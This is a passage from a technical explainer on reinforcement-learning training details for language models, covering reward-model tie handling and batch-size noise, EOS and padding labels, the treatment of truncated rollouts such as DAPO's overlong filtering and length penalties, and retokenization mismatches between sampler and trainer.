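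This explanation is an inference. Interconnects attributes the variation to the models and to Hugging Face's code, and doesn't report how many pairs had equal scores. A developer could test the explanation by counting exact ties at batch size 1 and checking whether the tied responses have identical token rows.

RewardBench contains pairs that could become identical in the same way. Its reasoning section has 984 pairs of correct and faulty code, and in many of them the two versions differ by only one or two tokens. If a length limit cut the code before that difference, even a perfect reward model would give both versions the same score, which would count as a wrong answer.

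A program that reads the score from inside the prompt gives both responses the same value. Strict counting treats that tie as wrong, so accuracy at batch size 1 would be 0%. In larger batches, rounding would break many of the ties and move accuracy towards 50%, so the bug would look like a weak model. Giving half a point for a tie would make the result 50% in both cases. If ties caused the difference between Beaver's two results, it would also have removed most of that difference.

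### How much error is unavoidable

Interconnects concludes that the software is sound. Its figures after the changes fall at the lower end of the 1 to 3% error it considers unavoidable. Across batch sizes, agreement varied by 1.1 percentage points for the strong model, 1.0 for OpenAssistant, 0.9 for Beaver with the correct template and 1.4 for Beaver with the wrong one.

These results don't support the further suggestion in Interconnects that models with larger average margins should be less sensitive to noise. The strong model's average margin was more than three times OpenAssistant's, but its highest and lowest results differed by 11 pairs, compared with 10 for OpenAssistant and 9 for Beaver with the correct template. The average margin is a poor guide to how many pairs are nearly tied.

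In those three runs, agreement was also lowest at batch size 1. This may be partly because a few ties remained after the developers turned off truncation, for instance where both responses in a pair were the same text. The wrong-template run doesn't fit this explanation, since its results at batch sizes 1, 5 and 20 were almost equal. If ties do account for part of the remaining variation, that part is avoidable.

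The choice of test pairs introduces sampling error. With 985 pairs and an accuracy of 77%, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, similar to the variation between batch sizes. Sampling error matters when a developer estimates a model's accuracy on new pairs. It does not affect the comparison when the same model scores the same pairs twice, so even a one-point difference must then come from the software or hardware.

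Interconnects also warns that a function in Hugging Face's Accelerate library that distributes data among processors can add or remove test examples, which changes the accuracy without changing any score. This problem did not cause the differences here, because the reported count is 985 pairs for every run.

### What RewardBench 2 changed

*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the pairs with sets of four responses, only one of them correct in most sections, so guessing scores 25% instead of 50%. The new benchmark is also harder, and models score about 20 points lower on average than on the first version. The paper doesn't discuss batch size or padding, so it doesn't show whether scores still vary with either.

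Best-of-four scoring reduces the possible effect of broken ties. If truncation makes all four rows identical, rounding puts the correct response first about a quarter of the time, compared with half the time for a pair. With 9% of the test set tied, switching from strict counting to random tie-breaking would add about 2.3 percentage points instead of 4.6.

In one of the methods Malik and colleagues use when a language model acts as the judge, the model rates each response separately from 1 to 10. Judges often give several responses the same rating, so ties earn partial credit. A judge gets half a point if the correct response shares the top rating with one other response, a third if it shares it with two, and a quarter if all four are equal. A judge that gives every response the same rating therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing.

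A new section called Ties tests how a model scores answers to questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A model does better if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one, and if the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the differences among the correct ones, so the size of the score differences matters as well as their order.

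The final score is an unweighted average of six sections, so the smallest sections are the most sensitive to noise. One changed result in the section on following precise instructions, which has 160 prompts, moves the final score by about 0.10 points, compared with 0.03 in the largest section, which has 495.

Errors of this size matter most when ranking reward models. In Malik and colleagues' results, the models in second to sixth place scored between 75.8% and 76.7%, so a one-point error could change their order. Such errors matter much less for PPO. The researchers used nine reward models from the same model family as the policy, with benchmark scores from 49.8% to 68.7%, and the resulting policies averaged between 59.5 and 60.7 on nine other tests. But when they used a reward model deliberately trained on reversed preferences, which scored 6.1%, the policy's average fell from 54.1 before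 PPO to 38.0. A lookup error that lowers a reward model's accuracy by a point or two may therefore barely change PPO's result, but one that reverses or erases most of the model's preferences would change it much more.

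## Ending and cutting off sampled responses

A rollout ends when the policy samples the EOS token or when the program cuts it off at a length limit. A policy that has not learnt to stop reaches the limit more often, and the developer then has to decide what reward to give an unfinished response.

### How a model learns to stop

Models usually learn to stop during supervised fine-tuning. The program gives the model a list of labels, which are the tokens it should predict, and writes −100 wherever a token should not count towards the loss. If the EOS token doubles as padding, a program that searches for padding by its number also gives the real EOS token a label of −100. The row for "No." from the first example, where EOS is token 2, shows the difference:

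```
Separate padding token (0)
tokens     1    3   11   12   13   14    2    4   21   25    2    0    0
labels  -100 -100 -100 -100 -100 -100 -100 -100   21   25    2 -100 -100

EOS token also serves as padding
tokens     1    3   11   12   13   14    2    4   21   25    2    2    2
labels  -100 -100 -100 -100 -100 -100 -100 -100   21   25 -100 -100 -100
```

With the shared token, the model still trains on "No" and the full stop but not on what comes next. This can happen even in a batch without padding, because the search removes every token with that ID.

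After a complete answer, such a model does whatever it learnt to do in earlier training. Most base models have seen EOS tokens between documents, so they may still stop sometimes. A model that stops with a probability of 0.2 at the end of each sentence writes five sentences on average, while one that stops with a probability of 0.9 writes about 1.1.

Huang and colleagues advise against using the EOS token for padding. They warn that a model trained this way often doesn't stop when it writes a summary, which could add to the known tendency of preference training to lengthen outputs. They used a separate padding token and report that their final model always learns to end its summaries with EOS. The samples they print from the 1-billion-parameter model end with EOS after supervised fine-tuning and after PPO, but the DPO sample appears without it. They did not train a model that used EOS for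 padding as a comparison, so they did not measure the harm.

PereLluis13 pointed out in *PAD token set to EOS* that the recipes in Hugging Face's alignment handbook reuse EOS as padding, which removes end-of-turn tokens from the loss. Yet the released model under discussion and its DPO version still seemed able to end their turns. The model may have learnt to stop in earlier training, or its developers may have departed from the recipe.

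### What current libraries do

Hugging Face's GRPO trainer still uses the EOS token for padding if a tokenizer has no padding token. An older version of the Hugging Face documentation warned that using the same ID for padding and EOS could stop a model from predicting EOS properly.

Hugging Face's current manual for supervised fine-tuning, *SFT Trainer*, describes a safer procedure. The program copies the labels from the tokens while it prepares the dataset, and later labels the padding positions −100. If it identifies padding by position rather than by token ID, the real EOS token keeps its label even when padding has the same ID. Developers who supply their own labels or batching code have to protect the EOS label themselves.

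The manual also warns that some base models, including Qwen's, have a chat template that ends a turn with a different token from the tokenizer's EOS token. Developers have to set the EOS token to the one the template uses, or responses may not end correctly.

An EOS token can also count towards the loss when it shouldn't. The *Hermes 4 Technical Report* (2025) describes an attempt to shorten a model's reasoning, the working it writes before its answer. The developers collected 10,709 samples that had reached 20,000 tokens of reasoning and inserted the marker that closes the reasoning. Training on the full text made the reasoning longer. They suspect that it taught the model phrases such as "Alternatively", which lead to more reasoning. They then tried training on the closing marker alone, but their software, Axolotl, always appended an EOS token and counted it in the loss. If each sample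 had ended at the marker, the model would have learnt to stop before answering, so they kept the answer in each sample and trained only on the marker and the final EOS.

### When a response reaches the limit

If the length limit cuts off a response before its EOS token, the program has to read the reward at an earlier token, where the reward model wasn't trained to score. The reward then depends on where the limit falls.

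In mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a verifier, a program that checks the final answer or runs the code. A response cut off before its answer normally counts as wrong, even if the reasoning was good. *PAEC* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, used a limit of 3,072 tokens to save computation. About a tenth of responses reached the limit at the start of training, and fewer did later. The paper acknowledges that the limit may have discouraged the policy from producing long responses.

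The main remedies differ in what they teach the policy. Suppose GRPO samples four responses to one prompt with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Three finish, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. The fourth is a good answer that needs 1,100 tokens and would have scored 3. The table gives each response's advantage, which is positive if training makes the response more likely:

| Treatment of the long answer | Score 2 | Score 1 | Score 0 | Long answer |
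|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the limit so that it finishes | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 | 1.34 |
| Give it −1 | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | −1.34 |
| Give it −10 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 0.36 | −1.71 |
| Remove it from the group | 1.22 | 0 | −1.22 | none |
| Give it −1 but mask its loss | 1.34 | 0.45 | −0.45 | none |

### A constant score

OpenAI's 2019 project on learning from preferences also used a score of −1, but based it on full stops. According to Huang and colleagues, who reproduced that project too, the program always sampled a fixed number of tokens (24 in the stylistic tasks), continuing even after an EOS token. It cut the text at a full stop between tokens 16 and 24, and gave −1 to any response without one in that range. The policy therefore learnt to end a sentence there, which made the texts easier for people to judge.

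Huang and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's 2020 summarization project gave a score of −1 to any summary without an EOS token, because they noticed that the released model always wrote fewer than 48 tokens and ended with EOS. They used the same rule in their reproduction. The rule gives every rollout a defined score and encourages the policy to finish within the limit, but they did not test training without it.

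Giving a score of −1 to a response without EOS penalizes it only if finished responses usually score higher. Human-written summaries average 0 on Huang and colleagues' reward models, so −1 is a mild penalty for a policy at that level. But for one post they print, the human summary scored −1.66, the fine-tuned model's summary scored −3.42, and the untrained base model's text, which broke off mid-sentence, scored −6.72. The rule would have raised the unfinished text to −1, above both finished summaries. It therefore rewards a policy for avoiding EOS if the policy's finished responses usually score below −1.

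A much lower constant removes that risk. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison and colleagues (2024) gave unfinished responses a large negative score, such as −10, in PPO training with a limit of 1,024 tokens. But a large penalty can make differences in quality between finished responses count for less. With −10 in the table, even the worst finished response has a positive advantage, and the gap between the best and worst finished responses shrinks from 1.79 to 0.42. PPO calculates advantages differently, but Ivison and colleagues also rescaled them within each batch, so a few very low scores could have a similar effect.

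None of the earlier open-source PPO programs that Ivison and colleagues compared, including AlpacaFarm's, used such a rule, and the researchers did not measure its effect separately.

### Leaving the response out

*DAPO* (2025), a reinforcement learning method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced a rule called overlong filtering, which masks the loss of every response cut off at the length limit. A good answer that runs too long is no longer penalized, but the policy learns nothing from it either. The rule also removes the penalty for a response that repeats one sentence until it reaches the limit.

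Filtering still favours short answers somewhat, since only responses that finish can earn a reward. The size of this effect depends on whether the long answer still counts in the group's mean. If the code removes the long answer from the group, the three finished responses have advantages that average zero. If the code only masks the long answer's loss and still counts its −1 in the mean, as in the last row of the table, the finished responses have an average advantage of 0.45, so training encourages finishing in general.

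Unsloth's *Advanced Reinforcement Learning Documentation* shows code that sets the loss mask to zero for any response without an EOS token. The option is off by default, and Unsloth recommends leaving it off because of unspecified problems with the KL term.

Filtering long responses is also off by default in Hugging Face's GRPO program, which cuts responses at 256 tokens unless the developer changes the limit. The program's default loss is called "dapo", but the name refers to how it averages the loss over tokens, and using it does not turn filtering on. The program has no setting for a constant score, but developers can write one into their own reward function, which receives the token IDs and can check for EOS.

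### A penalty that grows near the limit

DAPO's other rule lowers the reward gradually before the limit. If |y| is the length of the response, L_max the limit and L_cache the width of the penalty zone, the program adds

$$R_{\text{length}}(y) = \begin{cases} 0 & |y| \le L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} \\ \dfrac{(L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}}) - |y|}{L_{\text{cache}}} & L_{\max} - L_{\text{cache}} < |y| \le L_{\max} \\ -1 & |y| > L_{\max} \end{cases}$$

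to a correctness reward of 1 or −1. The developers set the limit at 20,480 tokens and the penalty zone at 4,096, so the penalty starts after 16,384 tokens.

| Response | Correctness | Length penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 16,000 tokens | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Correct, 18,432 tokens | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct, 20,000 tokens | 1 | −0.88 | 0.12 |
| Wrong, 5,000 tokens | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Cut at 20,480 tokens before its answer | −1 | −1 | −2 |

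A long correct answer always scores higher than a short wrong one, and length makes no difference below 16,384 tokens. Responses of 18,000 or 19,000 tokens lose part of their reward, so the penalty starts before the policy reaches the limit. A good answer that needs 21,000 tokens still gets the lowest score, unless the program also masks its loss.

### Measured effects on reasoning models

The DAPO developers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a base model with 32 billion parameters, and added their techniques one at a time. They tested each version on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition math problems, and averaged the scores over 32 attempts. Plain GRPO, which penalized cut-off responses, scored 30%. Filtering raised the score to 36%, a change to the clipping range raised it to 38%, and the gradual length penalty raised it to 41%.

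The six points from filtering are probably more than sampling noise. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a standard deviation of 1.2 points for a smaller model's average over 32 attempts at the same test. The difference between two such scores then has a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, so the three points from the gradual penalty are less certain. Neither standard deviation includes the variation between training runs.

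Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA ran the most informative comparison, training a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics in four stages with response limits of about 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. At each stage, they started from the same model and compared filtering out cut-off responses with giving them a negative reward. In the first stage, where about 30% of responses initially exceeded the limit, filtering was clearly better. Its advantage shrank in the second stage and almost disappeared in the third. In the last stage, the negative reward was better.

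The later stages also used harder problems, so the limit was not the only thing that changed. The final result comes from a model that had already trained with filtering in three earlier stages, so it is evidence for changing the rule late in training, but not for using a negative reward throughout.

Studies disagree about whether filtering helps at the short limit. Liu and colleagues note that the Skywork-OR1 project found no clear benefit from filtering at 8,000 tokens. But *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025), which compares reinforcement learning techniques on 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, found a substantial benefit at that limit and a much smaller one at 20,000.

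Its explanation is that at 8,000 tokens, the limit mostly cut off long but sound reasoning, which should not have been penalized. At 20,000, many of the cut responses were repeating themselves and would probably never have ended, so filtering them out prevents them from getting the low reward they should receive.

*rStar2-Agent* (2025), which trained a reasoning model that uses tools, dropped filtering for this reason. Filtering had brought no benefit and had increased the share of responses that exceeded the limit, many of which were repetitive. The paper went back to a negative reward and found that this helped the policy repeat itself less. This result seems compatible with *Part I*, where filtering reduced repetition among the cut responses of a model that had already learnt to follow instructions, because the two papers measured different shares. *rStar2-Agent* measured the share of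 all responses that were too long, while *Part I* measured the share of cut responses that were repetitive. If the number of cut responses per hundred rises from 10 to 20, and the number of repetitive ones among them from 5 to 6, the first share doubles while the second falls from 50% to 30%.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026) tested a compromise for programming models. It masks only a set proportion of the cut-off responses, and only those that are not marked incorrect and whose last 128 tokens differ from the previous 128. Final performance was better than with masking all cut-off responses or none, and the method avoided the rapid decline that followed masking them all.

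A repetition check can flag legitimate reasoning as useless repetition. rStar2-Agent tried a filter based on repeated phrases and found the two hard to tell apart.

### Length and quality

These rules change the length of responses as well as their accuracy. In *Part I*, filtering at the 20,000-token limit led to longer responses than training without filtering. In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, masking more of the cut responses made outputs grow faster and settle closer to the limit. Masking 30% of them made outputs grow about as fast as masking all of them, and also reduced the variety of responses.

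A higher accuracy may therefore mean only that more responses finish within the limit used for testing. Liu and colleagues provide a way to check this by testing the models from their last stage with limits of both 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. The table gives accuracy in per cent. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems, here in two versions.

| Training rule and test limit | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
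|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering, 32,000 | 70.2 | 62.3 | 52.0 | 45.1 |
| Negative reward, 32,000 | 71.4 | 63.5 | 53.5 | 48.0 |
| Filtering, 64,000 | 72.4 | 64.5 | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| Negative reward, 64,000 | 73.0 | 64.8 | 54.5 | 48.7 |

At the lower length limit, the negative reward leads by 1.2 points on both AIME tests. At the higher limit, the lead falls to 0.6 and 0.3 points, which suggests that much of it came from shorter responses. Even 1.2 points is close to the noise, since the difference between two averages of 64 attempts has a standard deviation of about one point. On the newer programming problems, the lead is 2.9 points at the lower limit and 3.0 at the higher one, so cut-off responses do not explain it.

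A judge may prefer a summary just because it is longer, so Huang and colleagues plotted how often the judge preferred the model's summary to the human one as a function of their relative length. Readers can use the plot to compare two policies at equal length, even if the rule for ending or cutting off responses made one policy write less.

### When a length penalty is a confound

A developer who wants shorter answers can reasonably penalize responses that exceed the limit, and doing so can improve accuracy later. In Liu and colleagues' first stage, the average response shrank from over 5,000 tokens to about 4,000, and accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 48.4% to 44.6%. After the second stage, the same model reached 56.7%, while one that had skipped the first stage levelled off at 51.8%. Liu and colleagues suggest that the tight limit taught the model to reason concisely, which helped once the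 limit was loosened.

The rule for cut-off responses confounds a comparison when the systems handle those responses differently and the experimenter attributes the whole difference in scores to something else. DAPO's full method scored 20 points higher than plain GRPO on AIME 2024, and nine of those points came when the developers added the two rules for long responses. Adding only those rules to GRPO might close much of the gap. *Part I* reports that a simpler method, Lite PPO, outperformed DAPO, and attributes this partly to Lite PPO not using overlong filtering. The methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't show how much filtering mattered.

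In safety experiments, giving cut-off responses a fixed score could change how often a model refuses, because refusals are short and rarely reach the length limit. Suppose a helpful answer scores 2 when it finishes but the limit cuts off 5% of such answers, while a refusal scores 1.5 and always finishes. If cut-off responses score −1, helpful answers average 1.85 and remain the better choice. If cut-off responses score −10, helpful answers average 1.4, so the policy would learn to refuse, even though the reward model gives a finished helpful answer a higher score than a refusal.

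## Passing sampled text back to the trainer

Many reinforcement learning systems keep only the decoded text of a rollout, so the trainer has to tokenize it again, which can produce tokens the policy never sampled.

### One string, several token sequences

Most tokenizers build long tokens by merging shorter pieces, and the pieces stay in the vocabulary. In the Qwen2.5 vocabulary, "The" is one token, but "T" and "he" are tokens too. The tokenizer always encodes a given string the same way, and the result is called the canonical encoding. The policy chooses one token at a time and can pick "T" followed by "he", which also decodes to "The".

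Suppose the policy writes the earlier response "Yes, very." with " v" (31) and "ery" (32) instead of " very" (24):

```
sampled       22 23 31 32 25  2
re-encoded    22 23 24 25  2
```

If this response has a positive advantage, training should make token 31 more likely after "Yes,". After re-encoding, training makes token 24 more likely instead. The full stop and the EOS token are still the ones the policy sampled, but the trainer computes their probabilities in a different context.

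Whether this causes an error depends on the trainer. If it compares its own probabilities with those recorded during sampling, it has five numbers for one and six for the other, and the program may stop. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) describes training runs that eventually fail in this way. But if the policy samples "HAVING" as "H" and "AVING", and the tokenizer splits it into "HAV" and "ING", both lists have the same length and the trainer pairs the wrong probabilities without an error. The mismatch is also hard to notice when a trainer recomputes the old probabilities from the re-encoded tokens, because the PPO ratio starts at 1, as it does in a correct run.

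### Three sources of changed tokens

Re-encoding is most common when training agents, which are models that work over many turns and call tools such as a calculator or a command line. The program that runs the agent, called a harness, usually exchanges messages with the model's server as text. vLLM's *No More Retokenization Drift*, by the team behind Microsoft's training framework Agent Lightning, lists three ways the tokens can change.

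The first is non-unique tokenization, as with "HAVING".

The second is the rewriting of tool calls. The server parses the model's call into a structured object, and the chat template later turns this object back into text. LMSYS's *No Token Left Behind* (2026) describes a case where the model wrote a call without spaces and the template added a space after every colon and comma. Some parsers also repair invalid calls. The trainer then receives a valid call in place of the model's invalid one, so training cannot correct the mistake.

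The third is a difference in chat templates between the inference and training software. Even if both use the same template, it can change earlier turns when the harness reapplies it to a longer conversation. The default templates of Qwen3 and Kimi K2 delete any reasoning before the last user message. Some harnesses send the output of each command as a user message, so the template deletes more of the policy's sampled reasoning after each command.

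Of the three, only non-unique tokenization always leaves the text unchanged. In *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, Dong and Qin (2026) constructed six cases of a re-applied template and nine of a rewritten tool call. The text stayed the same in two of the template cases and none of the tool-call cases, and in those two the tokens also stayed the same. Comparing the text before and after would therefore have caught every change in those 15 cases, but it cannot detect a word that has only been split differently.

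### How far a different split moves one update

Dong and Qin measured the effect of changing the tokens while keeping the text. They started from one saved model and computed three separate updates:

- an update on a batch of eight rollouts in their original encoding
- an update on the same rollouts with some tokens split into two shorter ones
- an update on eight different rollouts from the same task, in their original encoding

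The first two updates share the same prompts, text, rewards and advantages, so any difference between them comes from the tokens. If u and v are the changes that two updates make to the model's trainable parameters, the distance between them, relative to their average length, is

$$c(u, v) = \frac{\lVert u - v \rVert}{\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\lVert u \rVert + \lVert v \rVert\big)}$$

This is 0 for identical updates and about 1.41 for equally long updates at right angles. The ratio R compares the effect of splitting tokens with the effect of replacing the data:

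$$R = \frac{\text{average } c(\text{original}, \text{split})}{\text{average } c(\text{original}, \text{different batch})}$$

An R of 1 means that splitting tokens moves the update as far as switching to different rollouts does.

The main experiments trained Qwen2.5-0.5B to add three-digit numbers using LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the whole model. When Dong and Qin split one random token in each rollout, about one token in 25, R was 0.556. This is a large shift, because updates on different batches already point in quite different directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.308 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions).

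R increased with the share of tokens split in all four models:

| Model | 3% split | 10% split | About 33% split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.56 | 0.82 | 1.09 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.52 | 0.78 | 1.03 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.39 | 0.61 | 0.84 |

R also depended on which token was split. With one split per rollout, R was 0.715 when the split was at the earliest possible token and 0.433 when it was at the latest. An early split changes the context of more of the tokens after it, but this does not fully explain the gap, because R still differed when Dong and Qin compared splits with the same share of the rollout after them. Early and late tokens are also different words with different probabilities, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of position.

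The effect depends partly on the training method. Training all the parameters instead of using LoRA lowered the average R from 0.764 to 0.511. The optimizer also amplified small edits. For one random split, R was 0.426 when the researchers compared plain gradients instead of complete updates. None of the five training objectives they tried removed the effect.

Dong and Qin then checked whether the shifts cancel out over many batches by scoring how well the shifts from different batches aligned, with 0 for no shared direction and 1 for identical shifts. The score was 0.026 with 3% of tokens split, 0.145 with a third split and 0.160 with only the earliest token split, compared with about 0.01 for shifts caused by changing the batch. The score at 3% is within the noise of that comparison. At the two higher scores, the shifts would add up faster than random noise if the shared direction persists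 as the model changes, but they measured it only among batches at the same checkpoint.

The shared direction also matters for larger batches because a shared shift does not average out as random differences do. Dong and Qin predict that R would double at about 158 rollouts per batch for an early split and about 652 for a random split, but they have not tested this.

### Why reweighting cannot undo the change

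Importance sampling is a common correction for training on data from a slightly different policy. It multiplies each token's contribution by the ratio of the token's probabilities under the two policies. The Agent Lightning team argues that this cannot correct re-encoding, because the mismatch is not between two probabilities of the same token. Dong and Qin proved a related result for a simple model that stores its probabilities in tables.

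Suppose the only possible strings are aa, ab, ba and bb, with probabilities 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. One tokenizer treats each string as a single token, so its model has one table with four entries. The other treats each character as a token, so its model has one table for the first character, one for what follows a and one for what follows b. Both models start with the same probabilities for the four strings.

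The policy samples ab, and training takes a step of size λ. In the single table, raising ab lowers the other three strings, and the more likely ones fall further. The ratio of ba to bb therefore changes:

$$\Delta \log \frac{\pi(ba)}{\pi(bb)} = \lambda\,\big(\pi(bb) - \pi(ba)\big)$$

With λ = 1, the right-hand side is −0.1 and the ratio falls from 1.5 to about 1.36. In the character model, the step changes the tables for the first character and for what follows a. It does not change the table for what follows b, so the ratio stays at exactly 1.5.

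Reweighting can only change the size of each step. Any nonzero step changes the ratio in the first model but not in the second, so the two can agree only if neither moves. This holds whether the weights come from token probabilities, response length or clipping. The only exception is when ba and bb are equally likely.

A neural network shares its parameters across contexts, so the proof does not apply to it directly. The proof also shows only that the two updates differ, not that one of them trains a worse model.

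### How often it happens and what it costs

Dong and Qin chose how many tokens to split, so R measures sensitivity, not the damage in a real system. To measure how often re-encoding changes tokens in practice, they sampled 2,048 rollouts from each of the four models in each of three settings: addition, GSM8K school mathematics problems with a chat template, and the same problems without one. They decoded each rollout, tokenized the text again and compared the new tokens with the originals.

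For Qwen2.5-0.5B on GSM8K, the tokens differed in 4.1% of rollouts without the template and 5.2% with it. In every other case, they differed in at most 0.39% of rollouts. An affected rollout had 2.6 changed tokens on average, so at most 0.08% of tokens changed in any setting. The smallest share in the splitting experiments was 3%, over 35 times as high.

The experiments split tokens because too few sampled tokens could be merged for a proper test, but real re-encoding usually merges them. Of 274 passages changed by re-encoding, 201 had fewer tokens afterward, 65 had the same number with different boundaries, and 8 had more. In the few experimental batches that contained a merge, the shift per changed token was similar in size to the shift from splitting.

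Affected batches can be common even though the rate per token is low. If 5.2% of rollouts change independently, about 35% of batches of eight contain at least one changed rollout. The GSM8K responses were limited to 200 tokens, and at the highest rate, a 5,000-token response would contain about four changed tokens.

To see whether the shifts affect the finished model, Dong and Qin trained 18 pairs of models on GSM8K. Both models in a pair used the same fixed pool of rollouts in the same order, but one trained on the sampled tokens and the other on a version with a tenth of the tokens split. The model trained on the sampled tokens scored higher in 14 of the 18 pairs. Its average lead was 1.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 3.8, so the average effect could be zero.

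Dong and Qin's preregistered analysis gives a clearer result, a lead of 2.9 points with an interval from 1.0 to 4.6. It excludes two pairs in which the model trained on the sampled tokens finished below 10% accuracy. Because this rule removes cases where that model did badly, and the other model was ahead in both, the result for all 18 pairs is the fairer estimate, and Dong and Qin report it first.

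The test used over 100 times the highest rate of change in the audit and still did not establish an average loss of accuracy. For ordinary single responses, re-encoding that preserves the text is therefore unlikely to matter much to the final model. A small effect would be very hard to rule out, because pairs that differed only in the order of the training data had a standard deviation of 9.9 points. Detecting a one-point effect with 80% power would take roughly 770 pairs. The test also leaves out any feedback from a changed policy sampling new rollouts, because its rollouts came from a fixed pool.

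Agents may be more vulnerable because rewritten tool calls and deleted reasoning also change the text. He and Xie trained a Qwen3-8B agent to solve mathematics problems with a Python tool. In the run without the sampled tokens, the reward at first rose about as fast as in the run that kept them, but training collapsed before step 50. This is a single comparison, and it does not show which of the three sources caused the collapse.

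### What carries over to learned rewards

Dong and Qin studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer. Neither the proof nor the way re-encoding changes the policy's tokens depends on where the reward comes from, so the same mismatch can occur when a reward model trained on preferences supplies the score. The effect may be larger or smaller, because the updates depend on the rewards, and Dong and Qin tested only correct-or-incorrect rewards.

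Tokenization can also affect the reward when it comes from a reward model, because the model takes tokens as input and a different split of the same text can change its score. A program that checks the answer as text gives "The" the same reward however the policy split it. If the reward model and the policy have different tokenizers, the system has to re-encode the text anyway. Re-encoding need not be a fault, since the reward model probably trained on canonical encodings and may score them more reliably. The system can give the reward model re-encoded text and still compute the policy's loss on the tokens the policy sampled.

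Reward model training and DPO on a fixed dataset usually start from stored text, so every response gets its canonical encoding. DPO does not need the probabilities from sampling time, so re-encoding the text cannot cause a mismatch with them. If the policy itself generated the responses, however, DPO may still split the text into different tokens from those the policy tends to produce. Trained refusals also may not carry over to unusual tokenizations.

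### Keeping the sampled tokens

The remedy is to pass token IDs through the whole system, a design known as token-in, token-out. Hugging Face's rule is to never re-encode text that was decoded from tokens. The program may decode a response to find a tool call, but it uses that text only to run the tool. It appends the original tokens to a list that serves as both the prompt for the next turn and the data for the trainer.

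After a tool returns its result, the program tokenizes only the new message. Hugging Face finds the new tokens by applying the chat template to a dummy conversation with and without the tool message and keeping the difference. This works only if adding the message leaves the earlier tokens unchanged, which was true for 18 of the 19 model families tested. The exception was Qwen3, whose template drops an empty reasoning block once a tool message follows. A one-line change to the template fixes this.

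Some models need further adjustments where two turns meet. Qwen3 stops at its end-of-turn marker, but its template puts a line break after the marker, so the program has to add the line break. GLM-4.7 ends a response with the token that opens the next speaker's turn. If the next speaker is not the one that token indicates, LMSYS's system replaces the token and sets the replacement's loss mask to zero, because the policy did not sample it.

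The remedy also requires the inference server to return token IDs. Since version 0.10.2, vLLM can return them alongside the text if the developer sets the `return_token_ids` option. *ProRL Agent* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses token IDs from sampling through to training. Its successor, *Polar* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), works with harnesses that developers cannot modify. It places a relay between the harness and the model, records the sampled tokens and their probabilities, and masks everything the policy did not write. The training system in *Miles v0.1* (2026) has a similar component that keeps the token list for each conversation.

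*Agent Lightning v1.0* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that restoring the original tokens at the wrong moment can create a new mismatch. Suppose the policy sampled tokens 31 and 32 for " very" in its first turn, but the prompt for its second turn contained token 24 instead. If the trainer puts 31 and 32 back, the first response is correct, but the second now follows a prompt that the policy never saw. The original tokens therefore have to be restored before the policy writes its second response. NVIDIA's NeMo RL library has a function for this in the server that handles the requests.

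He et al. join two turns into one training sequence only if the second turn's prompt begins with the exact tokens of the first turn's prompt and response. Otherwise they start a new sequence. This keeps every response with the prompt that produced it, but it means processing some text more than once. In their coding runs, only 36% of rollouts remained a single sequence, partly because agents also summarize their history or hand work to other agents.

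Splitting a rollout can distort GRPO's advantages. Suppose a successful rollout with reward 1 becomes three sequences and a failed one with reward 0 remains one. The average reward is 0.5 per rollout but 0.75 per sequence. Using the per-sequence average gives the success less credit and the failure a larger penalty, only because of how the program divided the text. He et al. therefore calculate advantages per rollout.

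If an agent rewrites its history by replacing 30 turns with a summary, its next response follows a prompt that does not contain the original tokens. Hugging Face recommends treating everything up to the last rewrite as the prompt and training only on what follows. This method is accurate but can leave only a few hundred tokens to train on out of tens of thousands.

### When the tokens match but the probabilities differ

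Even if the trainer receives the sampled tokens, its arithmetic usually differs from the sampler's, so the two can still assign them different probabilities. Yao, Liu and colleagues found tokens to which vLLM gave a probability of 1 and the training library FSDP gave 0. This is numerical mismatch, and it needs different remedies from re-encoding:

| Cause | Text | Tokens | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
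| Non-unique tokenization | same | different | keep the sampled tokens |
| Rewritten tool calls or templates | usually different | usually different | keep the sampled tokens |
| Different arithmetic | same | same | match the arithmetic or reweight |
| Outdated weights in the sampler | same | same | update the sampler more often or reweight |

An experiment in *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (Xin et al., 2026) suggests that numerical mismatch between sampler and trainer can ruin a training run on its own. The researchers built a sampler, VeXact, whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. They trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with VeXact and with vLLM, using a simple form of GRPO that makes one update per batch. The reward on test problems reached 0.534 with VeXact, while with vLLM it rose to 0.293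 and then fell to 0.067.

In a GRPO run with a smaller model, the training reward stayed at about 0.93 with VeXact. With vLLM, the reward eventually fell to nearly zero when the trainer recomputed the old probabilities for its ratio, and dropped to about 0.4 when it used the sampler's own values. The average per-token difference in log-probability was small in these runs, but some tokens differed by nearly 1, a factor of about 2.7 in probability.

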